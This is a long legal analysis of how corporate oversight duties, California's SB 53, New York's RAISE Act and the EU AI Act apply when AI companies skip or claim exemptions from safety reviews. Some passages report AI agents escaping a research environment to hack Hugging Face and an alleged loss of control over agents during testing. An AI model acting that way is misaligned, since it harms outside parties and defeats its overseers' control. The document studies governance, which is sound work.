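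The SolarWinds case is more relevant to AI safety because the harm fell largely on people outside the company. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had put malicious code into an update that as many as 18,000 customers received. Shareholders alleged weak security, including the password "solarwinds123". Two committees of directors shared responsibility for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the full board on it for more than two years before the attack became public.

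Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in September 2022. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company and described the board's reporting as poor. But the shareholders had not alleged that SolarWinds broke positive law, meaning binding legal rules rather than company policies or good practice. He doubted that the oversight duty covered business risk when no law was broken, but he did not need to decide whether it ever could, because a poor reporting system was not an utter failure to have one. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

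The *SolarWinds* ruling is weak on catastrophic risk because a company's worst danger can be one that no law yet addresses, and directors are least likely to be held liable in an oversight suit over such dangers. The argument for limiting liability this way is that judges are poorly placed to decide how much safety work a board should have demanded when no rule specifies it, and that capable people would avoid serving on boards if any disaster could cost them their savings. Allen made a version of the second point in 1996.

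Boeing's second case, decided in August 2026, shows how much a working system protects directors. After the crashes, Boeing created an aerospace safety committee of independent directors and a new safety organisation that reported to it. Managers presented on safety at every board meeting. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, causing minor injuries, and shareholders sued again. Zurn, who had also heard the first case, dismissed this one. She had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by then, as Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes.

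The shareholders had treated nearly every report of a manufacturing problem as a red flag. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), Zurn objected that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She also held that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows, and that a general risk is not enough. Business Law Today's *Current Month (August 2026)* adds that many of the alleged red flags concerned business risks rather than legal ones. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that often advises boards, welcomed the decision, but its reasoning also makes sense for safety, because managers would have a reason to write fewer warnings if each one made directors easier to sue.

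### A board that hears "legal says no review is needed"

No court appears to have applied the oversight duty to an AI company's safety review, so the older cases are only a basis for predicting how one would rule. Suppose a CEO tells the directors that the legal department has decided a new model does not need review. The company releases the model, it causes serious harm, and shareholders sue.

For an information-systems claim, a judge would ask how the directors would have learned of the exemption if the CEO had not mentioned it. If the company's rules require every exemption to go to a committee of directors, the board has a good defence even if somebody broke the rules this time, because AmSouth's directors won on much the same facts. If the directors hear of exemptions only when an executive chooses to tell them, the shareholders can draw support from *Marchand*, the first Boeing case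 and the Teligent ruling. A company whose main product is an AI model would also struggle to argue that the model's safety is a side issue.

A claim that OpenAI's board had no oversight system at all would probably fail, because the board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Shareholders could still argue that management controls what the committee sees, because the committee doesn't have to receive safety reports before a release. But SolarWinds' directors won their case even though their committees told the full board nothing about cybersecurity for two years.

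A red-flag claim would be harder to win if the directors had heard only the CEO's statement. The statement is a reassurance, and under *Caremark* directors can assume that executives are honest unless they have grounds to suspect otherwise. A Delaware statute separately protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. A director who asks no questions may be careless, but the charter clause described above normally covers carelessness.

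If a director learned that the general counsel remembered the conversation differently, however, the directors would have reason to suspect deception about a matter they oversee. An earlier false statement would have a similar effect. If Helen Toner did discover, as Keach Hagey reported, that OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved only one of the three GPT-4 features Altman had described, the directors had grounds to check his next statement about the DSB.

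A good-faith response from the directors is enough, and it could be as simple as asking the lawyer, requesting the written decision or holding the model back until someone had checked. They would not have to prove that he had lied. McDonald's directors won because they had responded to the harassment, even though it was serious. Directors face the greatest legal danger if they hear the contradiction, understand that it matters and agree not to pursue it.

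An officer's liability depends largely on whether they made the claim or heard it. A CEO who tells the board that lawyers have cleared a model, knowing that they have not, directly breaches the duty of loyalty by deceiving its members. A plaintiff would not need to show that a reporting system had failed. A CEO who honestly misunderstood the lawyers has probably not acted in bad faith. Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo is consistent with either deception or an honest misunderstanding.

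An officer who hears the claim must address it if it falls within that officer's job. Murati, who was responsible for the technology, did about as much as the duty could require when she checked with Jason Kwon and sent the model through the DSB. A general counsel who learns that the CEO has misquoted the legal department's advice would also struggle to justify staying silent, because legal clearance is the general counsel's responsibility. Under *McDonald's*, that officer may have to tell the board. A finance chief who overhears the same remark probably has no such duty, unless it points to something very serious.

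Shareholders would still face the limit that *SolarWinds* illustrates. In 2023 no statute required OpenAI to send GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB. Skipping the review would have broken a company policy, and directors who knowingly allowed that would have had a fair chance of defending it as a business decision. That defense would be weaker where a statute requires the company to follow its own published framework, as some AI laws now do. Holland listed an intent to violate positive law among the clearest examples of bad faith, so directors cannot defend knowingly breaking the law by showing that it was profitable.

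The harm would also have to match the warning. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reads the latest Boeing ruling as requiring red flags to be closely related to the harm. If a company skipped its test for biological weapons and the model then leaked customers' private messages, the directors could argue that the skipped test was not closely related to the leak. And if the unreviewed model caused no loss, the company would have little to recover. *Conceptualizing Caremark* raises the related problem of how to calculate damages when the company made money by evading the rules. An AI company could easily profit from releasing a model early while the public carried most of the risk.

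### Who could have sued over OpenAI in 2023

The OpenAI directors who dealt with Altman in 2023 sat on the board of a nonprofit and owed their duties to it and its charitable purpose. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so nobody could bring a shareholder derivative suit on its behalf. Microsoft and other investors had invested in a for-profit subsidiary, whose operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits. Delaware law allows such agreements to limit or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe to investors.

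A state attorney general can sue to protect that purpose. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's did because the nonprofit operated and held assets there. But an attorney general oversees all of a state's charities and would have been unlikely to hear about a dispute over one internal panel. The nonprofit could also have sued its own directors or officers, but that decision was up to the board, which from November 2023 was a new board that had reinstated Altman.

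Musk found another route by suing as a co-founder and donor, but his was not an oversight claim.

An oversight claim against the directors who removed Altman would have been weak, because they acted after concluding that they could not rely on what the CEO told them. A Delaware court has since backed directors who removed a CEO partly for resisting them. The directors of Market Basket, a supermarket chain, suspended and then dismissed its CEO, Arthur Demoulas. Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026, after a trial. *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026) quotes his finding that they had "rationally concluded" that Demoulas's long resistance to board oversight was among the threats to the company. Market Basket is a family business divided by a feud, so the facts are very different. But the court applied the business judgment rule, under which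 judges do not second-guess a decision that directors make in good faith and on proper information. OpenAI's directors could probably have claimed the same protection, however badly they handled the aftermath.

### What changes for a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company is now a public benefit corporation, and the OpenAI Foundation is one of its shareholders. Any shareholder of OpenAI or Anthropic can inspect that company's records and bring a derivative suit if they meet the usual conditions. If either company went bankrupt, someone acting for its creditors could take over such claims. This happened at Teligent, where the plaintiff did not have to show that the board was too compromised to sue.

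The oversight duty applies to these companies as it does to others. Their charters may help shareholders argue that safety is a mission-critical risk, because directors cannot easily call a model's dangers peripheral when the company's stated purpose is to make AI go well for humanity. That argument is untested, and a stated purpose is not a law requiring any particular review.

A board that let a model skip review without considering the people it might harm could also breach the requirement to balance those people's interests against profit, even if it had a reporting system. But under the statute, if the directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith for the purposes of the charter clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders could ask a court to order the directors to balance those interests, but they would usually get no money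 from them.

Plaintiffs suing over the balancing requirement must also together own at least 2% of the company's shares, whereas in principle a holder of one share can bring an oversight suit. In a private company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that 2% would be worth billions, so only large investors could sue, and they often gain the most from a fast release. Once a company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough.

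## When a company's safety rules become law

In 2023 only company policy required GPT-4 Turbo to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though the companies write the rules and choose the tests themselves. Saying that a model doesn't need a review can therefore now be a claim about the law as well as about company policy.

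### What California's SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company cannot get under the threshold by counting only the latest round. The full set of duties applies to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

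A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, how it reviews test results before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it decides whether an update is big enough to need a new report. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

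A large developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments the framework called for, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

Some of the explanations companies gave in 2025 would not be valid under SB 53. The law has no exception for previews or experiments, so Google could not lawfully launch a model above the threshold and publish its model card three weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could say a model was "not a frontier model" only if it used less computing power than the threshold, which the company can check but outsiders usually cannot. A company could still call a release "a minor update", because its own framework sets out how it decides what counts as a substantial modification.

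Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, for example to combine with other software. Giving a model to a partner for its search engine would therefore normally count as deployment. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might say that a small trial like Microsoft's in India fits this exception. In-house use is not deployment, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

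SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore violate the ban if its CEO repeated a legal clearance that he sincerely believed but had no good reason to believe. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required review may be excused for saying the review was unnecessary, but it has still failed to comply with the framework. The ban is not expressly limited to public statements, but whether it covers what a CEO tells the company's own directors is untested.

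Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has the full set of duties.

### What changes for directors

The fine matters less to directors than the new legal duty, because knowingly breaking the law counts as bad faith in Delaware. Suppose managers tell a board that finishing the tests in its framework would delay a model by three weeks and cost $200 million in sales, while the fine would be at most $1 million. Before 2026, the directors could have weighed the costs and released the model without finishing the tests. If they did so now, they would be knowingly breaking the law for profit.

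The effect is limited because directors have to know that the release breaks the framework, which is hard to show when the framework is ambiguous. SB 53 also covers only the published framework. A review that a company runs out of habit, or under an agreement with a partner, is still just company policy unless the framework includes it. Directors therefore need to know which of the company's reviews are in the framework.

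The law gives directors no role in release decisions and lets the company design its own internal governance. It does create one channel to directors, through employees' complaints.

### Protection for employees who report a skipped review

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must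 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An older California law protects other employees who report violations.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company has to share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee reported today that the CEO had invented a legal clearance, the rest of the board should hear of it within about three months, even if the CEO didn't tell them. Directors who read the report and did nothing would have trouble claiming later that nobody had warned them. But a model can go from testing to release in less than three months, so the report could reach them too late to stop a launch.

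SB 53 does not list outside safety evaluators among the permitted recipients of protected reports. That gap may matter in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). The researchers replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni says he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-writers, who help AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers. Even if the researchers' account is right, telling an evaluator about a problem is not by itself a protected report.

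### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its *Preparedness Framework*, and therefore the law. The framework required special safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

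OpenAI answered that the safeguards were unnecessary. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. It interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests showed no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed this. It said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

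This is a claimed exemption, though better documented than those of 2025. OpenAI put its reasoning in the system card, and SAG took part. But the exemption is valid only if OpenAI is right about both what the framework means and what the model can do. The spokesperson said that SAG confirmed the model lacked autonomy, but did not say in the reply who chose the interpretation that made autonomy relevant. If that interpretation is wrong, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards even if it lacked autonomy.

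Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

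Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company that writes a vague one can choose the convenient meaning when a model is ready to ship. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework first, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a company may pick its own plan and change it as needed.

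### The complaint about Astra

The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September 2026, about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine the safeguards. But OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

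OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. A spokesperson said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices correspond to particular regulations.

That is a fair answer for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the *Preparedness Framework*, so readers learned how dangerous it thought the model was, and the missing tier is mostly a labelling issue. The same answer is poor for loss of control, because the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess it as a category. If OpenAI assessed this danger and left out the results, the omission is a problem under the duty to publish summaries. If it made no assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI could still argue that other tests in the system cards amount to the same thing, but it did not do so in its reported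 statement.

Neither complaint has led to any known enforcement action under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project is an advocacy group working from public documents, and OpenAI may hold records that would support or undermine the group's position.

### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovery. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Under the law's definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to be catastrophic. Deceptive behaviour by a model can count without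 any injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta said around the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

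In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but did not report a reply.

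The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so breaches of other statutes can be relevant. Still, a court could decide the case without settling what SB 53 requires of a company that disputes the meaning of its framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

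New York has a similar law, which will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols, and revenue now determines which developers count as large, as it does in California.

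The main difference for claimed exemptions is that New York will have a rule-maker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. If the department defined, for example, how much an update must change a model to require a new report, companies would have less room to rely on their own definitions.

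Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All these state laws face some risk from the federal government. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

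### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (DLA Piper, 2025), a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

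A code of practice details how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that does not sign must do so another way. Companies that sign the safety chapter write a framework and report each model's risks to the Commission's AI Office. The Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce those risks, so a company cannot escape that duty by writing a weaker framework.

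But the Act itself exempts research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the tests in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Their argument has some force, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, in a research environment that OpenAI meant to be closed.

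One reply is that the Act's preamble expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage those risks over a model's whole lifecycle. If the experimental model was a version of one already on sale, or of one that OpenAI later sold, its behaviour in testing is evidence about a product that the Act covers. The exemption might then protect the test itself but not a failure to take account of what happened in it. A weaker reply is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. The Act's definition of such testing does not fit well, because it describes a developer deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to leave.

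The question may soon get an official answer. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

California has no comparable exemption for research. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and companies' safety frameworks must address in-house use. SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported because the harm was too small. The EU's Act might not cover the attack either, because of the stage at which it happened.

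### Whether legal duties make frameworks vaguer

Critics can argue that laws like SB 53 punish companies for making precise promises. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Under SB 53, a delay like that could be a violation, while a company that had promised only to test "regularly" would be safe. The bill does not prescribe "any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so a lawyer who wants to limit a client's exposure has a strong incentive to remove numbers and add exceptions. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguous wording can help a company once someone complains.

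Companies have a real incentive to write vaguer frameworks, but nobody seems to have measured whether they have done so since SB 53 took effect, and the examples are mixed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is vague about in-house use, but OpenAI also promised risk tiers in it, after the law took effect. That promise is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over Astra. If regulators penalise OpenAI for the missing tiers, its lawyers may well advise it to drop the promise from the next version.

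Companies also loosened their rules before any law made them binding. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in spring 2025, months before California passed SB 53. A company that does the same today must publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes the change easier to notice and criticise, though the law does not require the reasons to be good.

Requiring a minimum level of detail in safety frameworks would weaken companies' incentive to reduce their legal risk by promising almost nothing. California has not settled on a minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how much detail to require among the choices the state still has to make.

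## When relying on a lawyer's advice protects, and when it does not

A director or executive accused of letting a model skip a required review may answer that the lawyers had cleared it. Whether that helps depends on which of two doctrines applies. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them, and it usually comes up when shareholders sue. The advice-of-counsel defence is for people accused of knowingly breaking the law, usually by a prosecutor or regulator. They try to show that they honestly believed a lawyer who told them the act was legal. This defence fails if they never obtained legal advice, whereas directors can use section 141(e) even if no lawyer gave an opinion.

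### Who can use section 141(e)

Uebler (2010) pointed out in *The Business Lawyer* that directors often have to rely on lawyers, bankers and other experts, and that Delaware had protected that reliance for more than six decades. The statute covers members of the board and its committees who actually rely on others in good faith while performing their duties as directors. They may rely on the company's records, and on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on an outsider, such as a law firm, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the outsider's expertise and the outsider was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

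The section covers officers' statements, including oral ones. When a CEO tells directors that the lawyers have cleared a model, the directors are relying on the CEO's statement and not on a legal opinion, because they haven't received one.

Section 141(e) doesn't mention officers. An executive can still argue that following a lawyer's advice was careful and honest, but no Delaware statute gives executives full protection for following it. Since 2022, a company's charter has been able to shield some senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in suits brought by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf. An officer who carelessly misreports legal advice may therefore have to pay damages when the directors who believed the report would not.

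Some people are both directors and officers, as Altman was in 2023. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010), a summary of Uebler's article, limits the protection to reliance "in their capacity as directors". A CEO who tells staff to ship a model is acting as an officer. Uebler argued that Section 141(e) should also protect directors with a personal interest in the decision, which would help a CEO who votes as a director on a launch and stands to gain from it.

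### Uninformed reliance in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*

Delaware's Supreme Court refused to protect the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The CEO, Jerome Van Gorkom, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, based largely on his 20-minute oral presentation. The directors had not studied the merger agreement, and the court found that Van Gorkom knew little about its essential terms either. He had proposed the price himself, and nobody asked how he had arrived at it. The finance chief told the directors that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but he had studied only whether the company could support the debt from a buyout, not what it was worth.

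Section 141(e) then protected directors who relied on officers' "reports". The court held that these presentations did not qualify, because a report had to be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". It found the directors grossly negligent, and the case settled for about $23.5 million.

Directors who made the same mistake today would probably pay nothing, because Delaware responded to the case by allowing the charter clauses on carelessness described earlier. The legislature also later added "statements" to section 141(e). But the good-faith requirement remains. Directors who repeat a CEO's statement about legal clearance without asking what the lawyers considered are relying on it much as Trans Union's board relied on Van Gorkom.

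### Six ways to rebut reliance

In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president. He left after 14 months with a package worth about $140 million. Shareholders sued, and the directors who had approved his contract said they had relied on Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay. Crystal later said he wished somebody had worked out what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz early. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders can overcome such reliance by alleging specific facts that show one of the following:

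- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence.
- Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame.
- The expert's advice aside, the board was grossly negligent to miss an important issue because it was so obvious and the information was reasonably available.
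- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The Disney shareholders had not alleged enough, though the court let them try again. The directors eventually won after a trial.

Several items on the list could keep a legal clearance for an AI model from protecting directors. Directors who agreed on a launch before the opinion arrived did not rely on it. A contract lawyer's assurance that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon is outside the lawyer's competence. If the board's papers include a table of safety tests with the biology row blank, the gap may be too obvious to ignore, whatever the lawyers wrote.

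### The advice-of-counsel defence

The usual statement of the defence comes from *Markowski v. SEC*, a 1994 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. To use it, a person must have told the lawyer everything relevant, asked whether the conduct was legal, been told that it was, and followed that advice in good faith.

The brokers' self-regulatory body demanded documents from Michael Markowski's securities firm, Global. According to vLex's *Markowski v. S.E.C*, he argued that he had delegated the record-keeping to a custodian and had reasonably relied on counsel. The court upheld his punishment, including a $50,000 fine and a two-year suspension. In *Dembski v. SEC* (2018), a decision on FindLaw, the same court applied the *Markowski* test for reliance on counsel to an investment adviser and found that he failed it. Passing the test does not guarantee a win, because the advice is only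 one part of the evidence about what the person intended.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution still has to prove intent. William Scully, who sold imported drugs, said his lawyers had told him the business was legal. The trial judge would not let him testify about what one of them, Peter Tomao, had said. Morvillo Abramowitz (2018) reports that the judge also told jurors that Scully had to produce evidence that he had honestly sought advice beforehand, disclosed all the facts, and followed the advice believing it was correct. In *United States v. Scully* (2017), the appeals court threw out his conviction. It held that Scully could describe the advice himself without calling Tomao. It also said a defendant does not have to prove that the advice justified the conduct, because the advice may be enough to leave jurors with a reasonable doubt about intent.

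Courts have applied similar rules to other advisers. Proskauer describes a case in which the defendants said they had relied on consultants. The judge left it to the jury to decide whether that reliance was reasonable, and noted that a contract term that the defendants would not rely on the consultants for legal advice might count against the defendants. An AI company that said an outside testing firm had cleared its model could face a similar dispute over what it had hired the firm to decide.

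Consulting a lawyer does not by itself show good faith. Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* (2025) bases this point on a recent fraud appeal, and adds that the lawyer must be qualified to give the advice and must know the relevant facts first.

Sam Bankman-Fried tried to get some of the benefit of this defence without fully raising it. A jury convicted him in November 2023 of defrauding customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. His lawyers wanted jurors to hear that company lawyers had been involved in matters such as loans to executives and a policy of automatically deleting messages. Prosecutors objected that jurors might assume the company lawyers had approved everything, without learning what those lawyers had been told or had advised. Judge Lewis Kaplan kept the subject out of the opening statements, then heard Bankman-Fried's testimony on it without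 the jury present. He let jurors hear about the lawyers' role in the message policy but excluded most of the rest. Bankman-Fried challenged the exclusion on appeal.

The lawyers' involvement was still relevant to Bankman-Fried's state of mind, because a person who brings lawyers into a transaction may be less likely to think it criminal. But the lawyers may have seen only part of the transaction. At an AI company, a general counsel might attend a launch meeting to discuss a licensing contract and never hear that testers had skipped a review. An executive could later say truthfully that "legal was in the room," even though the lawyer never approved skipping the review.

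Hearing secondhand that a lawyer approved something offers even less protection. A 2019 order in *SEC v. Lek* (Justia, 2019) describes traders who wanted to cite a letter from another firm's lawyers and that firm's statement that its lawyers had approved the trading. Nobody had sent the traders the letter, and they had not discussed its subject with the lawyers who wrote it. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked the judge to exclude such evidence. A product manager who hears from the CEO that legal has approved a release is in much the same position. The manager may honestly believe it, and that belief is some evidence of innocence, but the manager has neither told a lawyer the facts nor received advice.

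A person who uses the defence usually has to give up the confidentiality of the advice. The defence helps only where liability depends on the person's state of mind, so a sincere legal opinion would not excuse a company from its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework.

### The Boardwalk opinion

A written opinion from a major law firm may offer a client little protection if the lawyers wrote it to reach the answer the client wanted. Delaware courts have been considering such an accusation since 2018, and the Delaware Supreme Court's *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2025) recounts it in detail.

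Loews, a conglomerate, put its natural gas pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk in 2005 and sold part of it to the public. A federal tax policy made partnerships attractive for pipelines, and Loews wanted a way out if the policy changed. Boardwalk's partnership agreement therefore let its general partner, which Loews controlled, buy out the public investors on certain conditions. A lawyer had to give an opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge, and the general partner had to find that opinion acceptable.

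In March 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) announced that it would no longer let pipeline partnerships include an income tax allowance in the costs used to set their maximum rates. Boardwalk's rates expert thought two of its three pipelines were "relatively protected" and the third largely so. Most customers paid negotiated or discounted rates, and a maximum rate would change only after a formal case, which seemed unlikely. FERC also had not decided how to treat the pipelines' deferred taxes, which could offset the loss of the allowance.

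Loews's general counsel, Marc Alpert, asked Michael Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion. Rosenwasser had drafted the buyout clause in 2005, while at another firm. He reasoned that a pipeline's maximum rate depends on its costs, which include the tax allowance, so losing the allowance must reduce the maximum rate. His reasoning left out the deferred taxes and the chance that nobody would bring a rate case. One of his partners, a FERC specialist, told Loews that the announcement was not final and probably would not affect the rates. Barry Sullivan, a FERC expert Baker Botts had brought in, called the "indicative rate" meaningless.

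Baker Botts also had trouble deciding how large a reduction would be "material". Skadden, another law firm, thought 11% was probably too little, while Richards Layton, a Delaware firm, thought 12% to 13% would probably be enough. Baker Botts's final opinion relied on a reduction of "in excess of ten percent". A Skadden partner and former FERC commissioner told a colleague that in Baker Botts's position he would prefer to wait until FERC had acted.

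Baker Botts delivered a preliminary opinion on 20 April and a nearly identical final one on 29 June. Around the time of the preliminary opinion, Boardwalk publicly told FERC that it could not yet correctly assess the effect on its pipelines' costs. Skadden advised that it would be reasonable to find the opinion acceptable, but expressly did not give its own opinion on the rates. The general partner bought out the investors for about $1.5 billion. Hours after the deal closed on 18 July, FERC settled the open questions without affecting Boardwalk's maximum rates.

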